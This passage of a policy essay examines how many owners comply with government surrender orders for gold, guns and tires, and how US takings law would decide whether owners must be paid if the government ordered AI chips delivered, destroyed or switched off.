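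Hiding an item can reduce its value. Joel Cramer, a Connecticut gun seller, said he had registered his guns because he could not take an unregistered one out to shoot, and it would be "a $600 toy sitting in the closet doing nothing" (Cohen 2014, *New Law Stubs Toe On A Tough Unknown*). If hiding the rifle in the example halves its value to $750, keeping it is worth only $650 and its owner should take the $1,000. Gold is different because people who save it don't need to take it anywhere. A gold coin hidden in 1933 was worth more the next year.

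The gold recall is the best evidence that records themselves raise compliance. Unlike people who register a gun, the people on the Reserve Banks' lists had not volunteered for anything, yet most of them gave up their gold once federal agents visited. But the lists were combined with visits, and a list that nobody uses may achieve much less. New Zealand Police said during the buyback that they were contacting licensed owners of military-style rifles who had yet to comply. Connecticut had records of background checks for rifle buyers and could have compared them with the registrations. "They could send them a letter," the same official told Haar, though he ruled out an aggressive hunt.

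Records also help a government tell people what the law requires. Alan Gottlieb, a gun-rights campaigner, believed most gun owners did not know they had to destroy or surrender their bump stocks. A dealer in Illinois said some customers did not know the state's law covered many shotguns and some pistols, and complained that the state had not written to licence holders. Both men opposed the laws, but if they were right, some of the low counts would reflect ignorance rather than defiance.

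Once the deadline has passed, an owner may think that coming forward is riskier than staying quiet. The Illinois dealer said he would not register late because "you'd basically be saying you have an illegal weapon". But the state kept its website open and set no penalty for late registration, and another 6,200 people registered in January 2024, according to WBEZ's *Illinois assault weapon registrations by the numbers* (2024). That was a fifth as many as had registered before the deadline, so some owners will register late if the state lets them.

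### The 1942 tire plan

A government can also make people comply by withholding something they need. In 1942, when the United States was short of rubber for the war, its Idle Tire Purchase Plan required car owners to sell or give the government any tires beyond five per car. Railway Express offices collected the tires and shipped them to government warehouses, according to Tacoma Public Library's *Excess tires at Union Station, October 1942*. The government set the payments in advance in a published price list of about 60 pages, the Office of Price Administration's *Tires. Idle tire purchase plan* (1942).

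The government tied the surrender of tires to gasoline rationing, which was about to begin. Car owners had to register the serial numbers of their tires and turn in any extra tires by 21 November, or they could not get gasoline coupons (Mahwah Museum, *This Day in History*, 1942). From the next day it was illegal to use gasoline in a car whose owner still had idle tires, according to a notice reproduced by the Norwood Historical Society.

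Under the plan, a driver who kept an extra tire faced a large and nearly certain loss. If the tire was worth $10 to him and being able to drive through the winter was worth $100, he would lose far more by keeping the tire than by handing it in. The government did not have to find him, because he had to come to a ration board for coupons.

A hidden tire was also of limited use. Owners could not buy, trade or retread tires without involving the rationing authorities, according to the National WWII Museum's *Making Automobiles Last During World War II*. The notice promised that the government would do everything possible to supply drivers who later needed tires, which gave owners less reason to hoard.

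A driver who registered five tires and kept quiet about a sixth would still have received his coupons, and only a search of his garage would have exposed him. It is hard to find a reliable total for the tires collected or an estimate of the number people kept, so the plan illustrates how leverage works but is poor evidence of its effectiveness.

Gun laws use a weaker version of the same method. Cramer feared he could lose the right to own any guns if he did not register, and Canadian owners who keep banned guns after the amnesty risk losing their licences. The threat works best on people who own other guns they want to keep using.

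### Delay and doubt in Canada

Canada has extended the amnesty for the guns it banned in 2020 several times. The deadline had been 30 October 2026, but in June the government moved it to 90 days after the Supreme Court's ruling on the ban. The public safety minister said in Narcity's *Ottawa extends amnesty for owners of banned firearms* that he acted out of respect for the court and for firearms owners. PolySeSouvient, a group that supports stricter gun laws, complained that he had not even waited for the owners to ask a court for an injunction.

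Owners can't be punished during an amnesty, so they lose nothing by keeping a gun a little longer. But they do seem to respond to firm deadlines. New Zealand's police recorded more than 4,100 hand-ins in the last week of its scheme, according to Gulf Times' *Uncertainty over firearms numbers* (2019), and Canada's deadline for claiming compensation also produced a late rush. Canada's deadline for giving up the guns, which matters more for the final result, kept moving.

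The court case gives owners another reason to wait. The Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, the owners' group that brought the case, urged members who had declared guns to withdraw from the programme. Wilson (2026), in *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP*, reminded them that the programme's terms let owners withdraw until officials collect the gun. She argued that if the court overturned the ban, people who had already surrendered their guns would not benefit.

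Following that advice is a gamble for an owner who means to obey the law in the end, because the government says the programme is the only chance of compensation. In the earlier example, an owner who declares the rifle gets $1,000. An owner who holds out keeps a rifle worth $1,500 if the court strikes down the ban and gets nothing if it doesn't. Holding out is better only if the owner thinks the chance of winning is above two in three. AM800 CKLW's *Legal battle over federal firearms ban heads to Supreme Court of Canada* reports that the government had already won in both lower courts. Few owners therefore had good reason to be that confident.

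An owner could declare his guns before the claims period closed on 31 March 2026, then decide whether to withdraw when the police offered him an appointment. Some of the guns that Canadians have declared may therefore never be handed in.

Wilson also wrote that reducing the government's numbers was "essential", a motive that a calculation about one rifle leaves out. Each owner who refuses makes refusal safer for the others. If police can prosecute 100 people a year, they could reach 10% of 1,000 holdouts but only 0.1% of 100,000. An organised campaign can therefore lower the risk for everyone who joins it.

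There is little sign that this campaign worked. She published her appeal on 27 March 2026, during the late rush of declarations, and the total had risen further by June. But the total may still have included the guns of people who withdrew, and her appeal came too late to affect most of the earlier declarations.

Administrative problems also held the programme back. In a six-week trial in autumn 2025, officials collected only 25 guns. The Government of Canada's review, *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program Pilot*, says that owners had little time between hearing of the trial and the deadline, and that parts of the website may have confused them. Officials had deliberately chosen a place with few licence holders, so the low total reflects the website and the notice period more than Canadians' willingness to take part.

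Collection was a larger difficulty. In November 2026 the government named Quebec and four local police services or municipalities as partners, which together had agreed to take at most 12,836 guns. Gunn Reid, in *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected*, compares this with the more than 60,000 guns that people had declared outside Alberta and Saskatchewan, about five times as many. Other bodies were probably collecting too, because if the five partners had taken all the guns that federal payments covered by the end of September, each gun would have cost more than C$4,500. Owners who had declared a gun and were waiting for an appointment could still change their minds.

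### Refusals by states, provinces and police

Alberta and Saskatchewan have refused to help run the Canadian buyback. Along with Ontario, they argued against the ban at the Supreme Court in November 2026, according to Rebel News' *Supreme Court opens two-day hearing on Ottawa's 2020 gun ban*. Several thousand Albertans declared guns for compensation despite their province's opposition. By 31 March they had declared roughly 150 for every 100,000 residents, compared with about 170 in Ontario, 110 in Quebec and 270 in British Columbia. Alberta probably has more gun owners per head than Ontario or Quebec, so a smaller share of its banned guns may well have been declared.

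Police refusal to enforce a law may matter more, because it lowers the chance of punishment. In Illinois, dozens of sheriffs said publicly that they would not enforce the ban, and many gun owners doubted that anyone would charge them. The DuPage County sheriff changed his mind after other officials censured him and he learned that the law did not require him to check on owners.

A constituent recorded Canada's public safety minister saying that local police might lack the resources to enforce the law, according to Western Standard's *Supreme Court to hear challenge of federal 'assault-style' firearm ban*. Owners who heard that had good reason to think keeping their guns was less risky. However, no available figures compare registrations in Illinois counties where the sheriff refused to enforce the state's law with registrations in other counties. WBEZ found the lowest registration rates mostly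 in rural counties, which may have had more opponents of the law.

Several Australian states declined to join a national gun buyback after the Bondi attack. The federal government had offered to pay half the cost if the states limited the number of guns a person could own. By 1 July 2026 only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had agreed, according to *Firearms Amendment Bill 2026* (Tonkin, 2026), a briefing for members of Victoria's parliament. Queensland, Victoria, South Australia and the Northern Territory had not. Western Australia had already run its own buyback, which collected 83,764 guns and reportedly cut the number in the state by 24 per cent, and Tasmania had announced one.

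Among the governments that stayed out, Victoria wanted the federal government to pay the whole cost, as it had in 1996 by raising a national levy. Others objected to the burden on lawful owners and the lack of consultation, according to Back Country Bulletin's *Gun buyback hits wall as majority of states refuse to sign up* (2026). These reasons had little to do with whether owners would comply. Queensland passed new gun laws without a limit on gun numbers, and Victoria rejected a limit that its own reviewer had recommended.

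A refusal like this does not affect the compliance rate, which is measured only against guns that an order covers, but it can leave many guns in private hands. New South Wales estimates that its new rules affect up to 274,000 guns, about 24 per cent of those on its register. If similar rules in Victoria had affected the same share, they would have covered up to about 234,000 of the 975,951 guns registered there in 2025.

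### Replacement and last-minute buying

People who surrender one item can often buy another. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's *Illicit Firearms in Australia* (2016) reports that many owners spent their compensation on legal replacements, and that Australia imported more than 1.16 million guns between the start of the 1996 buyback and 2015. Imports averaged about 60,000 a year over that period, close to the 57,000 a year in the ten years to 1997. At that rate, it took about 11 years to import as many guns as the buyback had collected.

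The replacements were different guns, however. An Australian who gave up a self-loading rifle could lawfully replace it with one that he had to reload by hand. Replacement therefore did not undo the removal of guns that fire quickly, but it did undo most of any reduction in the total number of guns. The total has continued to grow since. Registered guns in Victoria rose by 19 per cent between 2017 and 2025, while the number of licence holders rose by only 8 per cent, so the average holder went from 3.7 guns to 4.1. A buyback two decades earlier is unlikely to be the main reason owners wanted more guns.

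A ban announced well in advance can also increase the number of items people own before it takes effect. The retailer RW Arms put a countdown clock on its website and heavily promoted the last chance to buy bump stocks before the ban took effect in March 2019. Anyone who bought one that month knew it would soon be illegal, and was probably less likely than earlier buyers to destroy it.

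## When does the US Constitution require payment for property taken, banned or shut down?

The federal government paid people who delivered gold in 1933 and paid nothing to people who surrendered or destroyed bump stocks in 2019. Both policies fell under the same clause of the Fifth Amendment: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". Courts also apply the clause to the states.

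Most disputes depend on whether the government acquired the property or only restricted what its owner could do with it. Courts nearly always require payment for an acquisition, but owners usually bear the losses from a restriction, even large ones. Justia's *Raisins, Regulations, and Politics in the Supreme Court* (2015) gives the example of a factory that must stop releasing toxins and find a costlier way to dispose of them. The government doesn't have to pay the owner not to pollute, but it would have to pay for the factory's trucks if officials took them to haul the waste away.

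An order to retire AI chips could be either an acquisition or a restriction on use. Suppose a company owns 32 H100s, worth about $1 million at 2025 prices. An order to deliver them to a government warehouse looks like an acquisition, while an order to leave them unplugged looks like a restriction, even though the company might lose the same amount.

### When the government acquires property

The leading case on goods, as opposed to land, is about raisins. Under a 1937 federal law, growers in some years had to give up part of their crop without payment, which kept raisins off the market and raised the price. As New Hampshire Municipal Association's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* explains, growers sent their raisins to a handler, who set aside the government's share and paid them only for the rest. The government sold the reserve raisins or gave them away, and returned any profit to the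 growers. The Hornes, a California raisin-farming family, refused to take part, and the Department of Agriculture fined them.

In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for the Hornes. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the government must pay when it takes personal property, just as it must when it takes land. He rejected the government's argument that giving up some raisins was a condition of being allowed to sell the rest, much like a pollution rule. According to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, he also held that the profits returned to growers counted towards their compensation but did not change the fact that the government had taken the raisins.

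The vote was five to four, but eight justices agreed that the government had taken the raisins. Three of those eight disagreed with Roberts only about what should happen next. Legal Planet (2015) reports that only Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the Court should have judged the scheme as a restriction.

The government's purpose in *Horne* was to keep raisins off the market. Officials could have done this without acquiring any, for example by forbidding a grower with 100 tons to sell more than 70. Roberts accepted that such a limit might cost the grower as much as handing over 30 tons, but wrote that the Constitution is "concerned with means as well as ends". Under the same rule, a government that wanted to take chips out of use would have to pay if it chose to collect them.

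The Court extended the idea of acquisition in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had given union organisers a right to enter farms and speak to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The state took no land, but six of the nine justices held that it had taken the owners' right to keep other people out. JD Supra quotes the Court's rule that a regulation that "results in a physical appropriation of property" is a per se taking, meaning that a court finds a taking without weighing the public benefit against the owner's loss. Runkel, in *SCOTUS*, adds that a temporary appropriation is still a taking, and that its length affects only the compensation owed.

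Roberts also listed entries that do not require payment. According to Merrill (2025), in *The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”*, they are isolated trespasses by officials, entries to prevent a greater harm, lawful arrests and searches, and inspections under health and safety rules. The Court treated these inspections as a reasonable condition of permission to do something risky. The government could therefore probably inspect a licensed data centre without paying its owner.

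Equipment that officials leave behind is a harder case. Merrill, a law professor at Columbia, cites *Hendler v. United States*, in which a federal appeals court found a taking because the government had installed monitoring wells on private land without the owners' consent. If officials bolted a monitoring device to the company's racks, the company could make a similar claim, though the payment might be small. Software that reports a chip's location is less like the wells because it takes up no physical space, and no settled rule covers it.

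Shares in a company are also property, and a forced transfer of them to the state would be a different kind of acquisition. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take half the stock of the major AI producers. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that this would violate the Takings Clause. Law professors write the blog, which is often libertarian, but this argument does not need an unusual reading of the law.

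### When the government restricts what owners can do

A restriction can also be a taking if it goes far enough, and judges usually decide with a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978). The city had made Grand Central Terminal a protected landmark and refused to let its owner build an office tower on top. The Court found no taking. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes the three things that judges now consider:

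- how much of the property's value the rule removes
- whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner invested
- whether the government's action has the character of a classic seizure of property

Musser calls the meaning of the third factor "often mysterious", and the Court has never said how much weight each factor carries. Owners therefore find it hard to predict the result, but they seldom win.

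Suppose a new law lets the company with 32 chips use them for inference but not for training, and its yearly rental income from them falls from $400,000 to $300,000. Courts have allowed much larger losses. The company's expectations would depend on when it bought the chips. A buyer in 2022 had little reason to foresee a ban on training, but one who bought after Congress began debating it took a known risk. Since the law would apply to everyone and transfer nothing to the state, the company would very probably lose a suit for compensation.

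The Court treated goods the same way in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979). Congress had banned the sale of eagle feathers, including feathers in old artefacts that dealers had acquired lawfully. The Court held that the ban was not a taking of the dealers' stock, because they could still possess it. The ruling would help, for example, a government that banned the resale of chips but let their owners keep and run them.

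In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court made an exception for extreme losses. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and the state later barred him from building houses on them. The Court held that a rule which removes all economically beneficial use of land is automatically a taking, unless the law of property or nuisance already forbade the use. As an example of a forbidden use, Justice Antonin Scalia described a nuclear plant on an earthquake fault. The state could order the owner to remove it without paying, because the owner never had a right to endanger the neighbours.

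Scalia wrote in the same opinion that an owner of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it "economically worthless", because states have traditionally had so much control over commercial dealings. This remark matters more for chips than the ruling does. If courts followed it, a rule that destroyed the whole value of the 32 chips would not automatically be a taking, whereas a rule that did the same to land would be.

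The remark isn't a firm rule. The case was about land, and the Court didn't need the remark to decide it. Scalia also limited it by adding "at least" if the property's only productive use was sale or manufacture for sale. A dealer's stock of feathers fits that description, but a chip in a data centre earns money by computing, so the company could argue that Scalia was not talking about property like its own.

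Judges have disagreed about whether the total-loss rule covers property other than land. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. Musser explains that one judge in the majority applied the rule to the companies' secrets. The other thought it covered only land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test.

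### Goods that the state considers harmful

Governments that ban goods without paying usually rely on the police power, the state's authority to restrict harmful uses of property. Kansas prohibited making beer after Peter Mugler had built a brewery there, and the brewery lost most of its value. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because it had only stopped him from using his property in a way that the legislature considered harmful to the public.

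*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) went further, because the state required owners to destroy property that was harmless to them. Virginia's apple growers were losing crops to cedar rust, a fungus that lives on red cedars for part of its life. The state ordered people near the orchards to cut down their cedars and did not pay them for the loss of the living trees. The Court upheld the order, reasoning that Virginia had to choose between two kinds of property and could prefer the more valuable one.

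This precedent is useful to a government that wants to destroy chips, because the cedars were lawful and their owners had done nothing wrong. But the trees carried the fungus, and cutting them down was the only practical way to stop it. A chip owner would argue that the state could forbid the dangerous computation and leave the hardware alone.

An owner could also question whether an order to retire chips would prevent a harm. If the order was meant to stop a particular dangerous training run, it fairly clearly would. If it was meant to give safety researchers more time, an owner could call that a public benefit, for which the public should pay. Scalia thought the difference between preventing harm and conferring a benefit was "often in the eye of the beholder". Merrill thinks he exaggerated and that most cases are easy to classify.

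Courts have rejected compensation claims over bump stocks that people bought lawfully before the government banned them. RW Arms, the supplier that gave up its whole inventory, was among the plaintiffs in *The Modern Sportsman v. United States*. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case in 2019, holding that the government had used its police power to protect the public and had not taken the devices for public use. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the federal appeals court that reviews such claims also ruled against owners, but for a narrower reason. Congress had banned private possession of new machine guns in 1986 and given an agency power to interpret the ban, so anyone who bought a bump stock owned it subject to the risk that the agency would validly classify it as a machine gun.

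Another appeals court upheld Maryland's own ban against a takings claim in *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020). The owners relied on *Horne*, but the majority held that Maryland, unlike the Department of Agriculture in that case, had not required anyone to hand property over to the government or a third party. One of the three judges dissented on this point, reasoning that an owner who must get rid of an item loses it wherever it goes. In 2018 a third appeals court had rejected a similar claim against New Jersey's magazine ban, partly because owners could alter their magazines and keep them.

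Three years later, *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) undermined the reasoning in *McCutchen*. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that a bump stock is not a machine gun and that the agency had exceeded its authority, so owners had never held their devices subject to a valid federal ban. But the Court was interpreting a statute and did not decide whether owners were owed payment. *Cargill* also left the Maryland ruling in place because that case concerned a state law.

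The ruling that the agency had no authority to ban bump stocks does not help people who had destroyed theirs claim compensation. Courts generally award payment for a taking only if the official had authority to act, as Judge Woolsey explained in the Campbell gold case. Owners also have only six years to bring such claims against the federal government, and the ban took effect in March 2019.

These cases give a government only limited support for banning chips without payment. Machine guns had been under strict federal control since 1934, and buyers of gun accessories know that the market is heavily regulated. Before 2026, no comparable law gave buyers of AI chips reason to expect that they might have to give them up.

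### Mines closed and property destroyed in war

Nine years after the gold recall, the government closed gold mines when the country was at war and short of copper, other metals and skilled miners. According to the Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958), the War Production Board, which directed wartime industry, first gave gold mines the lowest priority for machinery and supplies, then on 8 October 1942 ordered nonessential ones to close. Owners had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except the work needed to keep the mine safe and in repair. Small mines could continue at a limited rate. McKinney (2018) notes that gold mining was the only American industry the government ordered to close during the war.

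The Board never took possession of a mine or made owners sell their equipment. In November 1942 it barred them from selling certain machinery without permission and required an itemised list of what they had. It lifted the order on 30 June 1945.

Six mining companies sued for the income they had lost, and the Court of Claims ruled for them because it found the order arbitrary and without rational connection to the war effort. The government estimated that it might have to pay $30 million to $60 million. The Supreme Court reversed the decision. Justice Harold Burton wrote that the government had not occupied or used the mines and did not need them or their gold. It only wanted them to stop using equipment and labour. He conceded that the number of gold miners who moved to other metal mines was "disappointingly small", but he thought the Board had made a reasoned decision, and he did not require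 the order to have succeeded.

The result would have been different if the government had run the mines itself. In 1943 it seized a coal mine to prevent a national strike and operated it for a time. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* that this was a taking, and the owner recovered the part of its losses caused by wage increases during the government's control.

*Central Eureka* is the closest precedent for an order to switch chips off, because in both cases the owner keeps the property and the government wants only to stop an activity. But Burton relied heavily on the war, so a judge could decline to follow him in peacetime. He wrote that temporary economic restrictions were insignificant compared with the loss of life and freedom that war demands, and he cited earlier wartime cases in which the Court had been reluctant to require payment.

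The length of a shutdown also matters more for chips than for gold. The mines were closed for about two and a half years, and their owners still had the ore afterward. A chip that stays off for that long loses much of its value because faster ones have replaced it. Even a temporary shutdown could therefore cost the owner of the 32 chips most of their $1 million, which makes the comparison with the mines less helpful to the government.

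The government has also avoided payment for property that it destroyed in wartime. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Court held that it owed nothing for oil facilities in Manila that the US Army had blown up to keep them from approaching Japanese forces. Merrill contrasts this with *United States v. Russell* (1871), where the government had to pay for steamboats that it seized and used to carry supplies for the Union army.

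A government could argue that it was destroying chips for the same reason, to keep them from people who would use them dangerously. The comparison would be strong if a hostile force were about to capture a data centre, but it is weaker for an order to every owner in the country, most of whom would never attempt a forbidden training run. The army in Manila also had no time to arrange anything else, whereas a law with a deadline months away would give the government time to pay.

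### Merrill's reading of "taken for public use"

The *Caltex* and *Russell* cases are central to Merrill's theory of when the government must pay. The Supreme Court has never given a general principle. It assumes that any appropriation requires payment, then makes exceptions for taxes, fines, forfeitures, nuisances, emergencies and other cases that judges have traditionally excluded. Merrill proposes to replace this list with a test based on the Constitution's words "for public use". He reads them as describing the takings that require payment, which are those in which the government forces an owner to transfer a specific asset for use as a component of a public project. Most scholars instead read the words as a limit on the purposes for which the state may take property.

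Under this reading, the state pays for land that becomes part of a road, but not for illegal drugs that it seizes and burns. Merrill argues that the grammar supports him, because the clause does not prohibit taking property for private use. He also notes that colonial laws generally promised payment when the government took substantial land for courthouses, prisons or forts, and that 304 of the 308 modern appeal decisions he surveyed concerned land. St. George Tucker, a lawyer writing soon after the Bill of Rights was adopted, thought the clause was probably meant to stop the army from seizing supplies without payment, as it had often done during the Revolution.

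If courts adopted the theory, whether the government had to pay for chips would depend on what it planned to do with them. It would have to pay for chips that it moved to a public research centre, because they would be a building block in a project. Chips that it collected and shredded would be more like the burned drugs. The 1933 gold recall would probably require payment because the metal went into the national reserve, although Merrill excludes taxes on the ground that modern money is only a unit of exchange.

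One objection is that the theory would let the government destroy property without paying if it did not want to use the property. The Supreme Court warned against a similar result in *Pumpelly v. Green Bay Company* (1871), where a dam authorised by Wisconsin had permanently flooded a man's land. The Court said it would be "very curious and unsatisfactory" if the state could destroy property completely and owe nothing because it had not literally taken it for public use. Merrill answers that the land was in effect part of the dam project, since the dam could not work without flooding it, and that the state should have bought it. His answer accounts for *Pumpelly*, but it is less help to an owner whose chips the state only wants to get rid of.

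*Horne* also fits the theory poorly. The government took the raisins mainly to keep them off the market, and eight justices still found a taking. A defender could say that supporting raisin prices was itself a public project and that officials sold some of the crop. But by that reasoning retiring chips could be a public project too, and judges could no longer use the theory to decide which seizures require payment.

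Merrill thinks governments need compulsory purchase mainly because an owner can hold out. If a road needs 100 plots, for example, the last owner can demand almost any price. He acknowledges that Ilya Somin, in *The Grasping Hand*, and Claeys (2025) are sceptical of this explanation. A chip buyer normally doesn't face this problem, because one H100 can replace another. But a government that wanted to retire every chip would face it, because the danger depends on how many chips remain, and the last owners could raise their price.

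For hard cases, Merrill also suggests extending a test that courts already use when a city demands land in exchange for a building permit. Courts ask whether the demand is connected to a harm that the building would cause, and whether it is roughly proportional to that harm. Merrill would ask the same questions of regulations more widely and treat those that fail as takings. For chips, the answer would depend on the size of the cluster. The company's 32 chips would need about a year to reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, while a very large network could pass it within hours. An order to destroy the small cluster would therefore be harder to defend as proportionate, although its owner would lose as much per chip as the large network's owner.

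No court has adopted the theory, and the Supreme Court's recent decisions weigh against it because they have expanded the set of automatic takings. It is most useful as an argument for government lawyers if the government destroys what it collects.

### Four orders for the same chips

Whether the Constitution requires payment for the 32 chips depends on what the government orders the company to do. Each case assumes that Congress has clearly authorised the order, since an order from the wrong official raises separate problems.

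| Order | Closest cases | Does the government have to pay? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the chips | *Horne*, *Cedar Point* | Yes, very probably | Well settled if the government keeps or sells them, less so if it destroys them as dangerous |
| Destroy the chips yourself | *Miller*, *Modern Sportsman* | Probably not, if judges accept that the chips are dangerous | Unsettled for goods with many lawful uses |
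| Stop possessing the chips | *Maryland Shall Issue*, the New Jersey magazine case | Probably not, while owners can sell or alter them | Fairly well settled for weapons, untested for computers |
| Keep the chips switched off | *Central Eureka*, *Penn Central* | Not for a short closure in wartime | Open for a long closure in peacetime |

An order to deliver the chips would most clearly require payment, because the company would lose them to the state, as the Hornes would have lost their raisins. The government's best argument would be that it was seizing dangerous goods, as health officials seize rotten food, but chips are not dangerous in that sense and most owners use them lawfully. The government also couldn't avoid paying by making delivery a condition of a licence, for example by letting the company keep operating 24 of its chips if it gave up eight, because the Court rejected that kind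 of bargain in *Horne*.

The same reasoning may apply to plans that don't change who owns the chips, such as MIRI's proposal to move small clusters to shared sites. The company would lose physical possession, and *Cedar Point* suggests that even a temporary loss could be a taking. The payment might be modest, because the company could still use the chips.

If the government ordered the company to destroy its chips, the government would acquire nothing, so *Horne* would not apply directly. But the company would still lose the chips' entire value. Its lawyers could argue that the total-loss rule should cover productive equipment as well as land, that the chips themselves harm nobody, and that monitoring would have been enough. The government would cite the cedar tree case. Much would depend on how convincingly it could show that the chips endangered the public, and judges tend to defer to legislatures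 on such questions. A company that obeyed a destruction order without first obtaining a ruling would take a serious financial risk.

A ban on possession gives the company more choices, which weakens its claim. If it could sell the chips to a licensed data centre for $700,000, it would have lost 30 per cent of their value, which is unlikely to be enough under *Penn Central*. If every other owner had to sell at the same time, the price might fall to $100,000, and the claim would be much stronger. Being allowed to export the chips would protect some of their value, but a government worried about foreign AI projects would probably forbid it. If the government closed every market, a ban on possession would be little different from an order to destroy.

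A shutdown order is formally the least intrusive measure. In a war, a claim over a closure of a few months would probably fail under *Central Eureka*. In peacetime, judges would apply the *Penn Central* factors, and a closure without an end date would remove nearly all of the chips' value while leaving the company to pay for their storage. If officials took control of the data centre to keep the chips off, the case would also begin to resemble that of the seized coal mine.

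The form of the order also affects the remedy. Under the Takings Clause, an owner can normally recover money but cannot stop the government from taking the property. *The Compensation Constraint and the Scope of the Takings Clause* (Merrill, 2021) reports a consensus on this point. An owner who believes an order is arbitrary must usually ask a court to block it instead, as Burton noted in *Central Eureka*. The tobacco case shows that a law with no way to claim payment is more vulnerable, so Musser advises legislators to provide one, such as arbitration.

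Under these rules, a government is more likely to have to pay for chips that owners deliver than for chips it orders them to destroy, which gives it a financial reason not to collect them. But when owners are told to destroy goods at home, officials have no reliable count, as happened with the bump stock ban.

### AI developers' claims over disclosure

An AI developer has already used the Takings Clause to challenge a regulation, though the case concerns information rather than hardware. California's AB 2013 requires companies that offer generative AI to publish general information about their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets without payment.

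The argument depends on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as private property. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their test data, and for some years the law guaranteed its secrecy. The Court held that the agency had to compensate a company if it used that company's data from those years to approve competitors' products. Publication is a greater threat, because a trade secret loses its legal protection once it is public. According to Musser, secrecy is often AI companies' only legal protection for their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

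In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI had not shown that the law would make it reveal any particular trade secret. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the judge ruled only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law was constitutional.

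xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case, records that it filed its opening brief on 15 May. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in July arguing that the public needs more information about these systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries of their training data under the law, according to the Institute for Law & AI, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that any company that complies must give away valuable secrets.

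The case could matter for chip policy because monitoring can reveal companies' secrets. A register of where a company keeps its 32 chips reveals very little, but inspectors who checked what a developer was computing might learn how it trains its models. The developer could claim that this information was its property. Its claim would be weak if the government kept the information confidential and used it only to check compliance, because the secret would keep most of its value. Under plans that let the United States and China audit each other's data centres, foreign inspectors might see the same information, and the developer could plausibly say that its secret was lost.

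## How much would owners of surrendered AI chips have to be paid?

If an order to surrender AI chips is a taking, the government owes just compensation, which courts normally measure by fair market value. The U.S. Supreme Court described market value in *United States v. Miller* (1943) as "what a willing buyer would pay in cash to a willing seller". For chips, this would usually mean their resale price on the day of the taking. The price the owner paid does not matter, and the chips' earnings matter only because they affect what a buyer would offer.

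The Court said in the same case that an owner should end up as well off as if the government had taken nothing, but the market value rule often leaves owners worse off. Courts usually award nothing for the profits a business loses without its property, or for goodwill, the value of its reputation and customers. They also ignore the government's special need for the property and any special value it has to its owner. If a company had spent $2 million adapting its software to its own chips, for example, it could not add that to its claim unless a buyer would have paid for the adaptation.

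### Land, a tugboat and a store of pepper

Prices are hardest to judge when the government has changed them. The Supreme Court dealt with this in three cases between 1943 and 1950.

In *Miller*, the government needed a strip of land in California to reroute a railway that its new dam at Shasta would flood. The land had been mostly brush until developers began to subdivide it, and by 1938 it had a settlement on it. The owners wanted the full market value on the day of the taking. The trial judge told the jury to exclude any increase in value that the project had caused after August 1937, when Congress authorised it. The Supreme Court agreed, because the land had probably been within the project since then and anyone who paid extra for it was speculating on what the government would have to pay. If the government had not originally planned to use the land and took it only later, the owners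 would have been paid for the increase.

The government had deposited $2,550 in advance for one tract with three owners, who received $850 each. The jury awarded them less, so they had to repay the difference with interest.

The rule can also help owners. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Court said that judges must ignore a fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking.

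In March 1942 a man named Cors bought a worn-out, 47-year-old tugboat from the Coast Guard for $2,875, then spent $5,699.78 on repairs. Seven months later the government requisitioned it to heat fuel oil for warships and offered him $9,000. He took three-quarters of that, as the law allowed, and sued for the rest of the $20,000 he thought the tug was worth. The Court of Claims awarded him $15,500, although it found that the war had added $5,000 to the price, partly because the government itself needed vessels.

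In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that award. Justice William Douglas wrote that a price raised by the government's own urgent demand was "a hold-up value, not a fair market value". The government could deduct any increase due to its need for that type of ship, its earlier requisitions of similar ships or the likelihood of more, but not a general rise in prices. The Court sent the case back because nobody had worked out how much of the $5,000 the government had caused.

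Almost none of the rise in tug prices turned out to come from the government's own demand. In *Cors v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Court of Claims considered evidence that the government had acquired 41 of New York Harbor's 525 tugs. It had taken only four of the 80 tugs of Cors's type. The war had raised prices mainly by filling the harbour with ships, and the court held that tug owners could keep that benefit like any other business whose trade had improved. Cors received the full $15,500, plus 4 per cent interest, eight and a half years after he lost the boat.

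The third case was about black pepper, which the Commodities Trading Corporation had bought since 1933 as an investment because its price tended to rise and fall in cycles. During the war the Office of Price Administration set a maximum price, and the company held 17 million pounds, expecting to sell for more once controls ended. In May 1944 the War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds. It offered the maximum price of 6.63 cents a pound, and the company asked for 22 cents.

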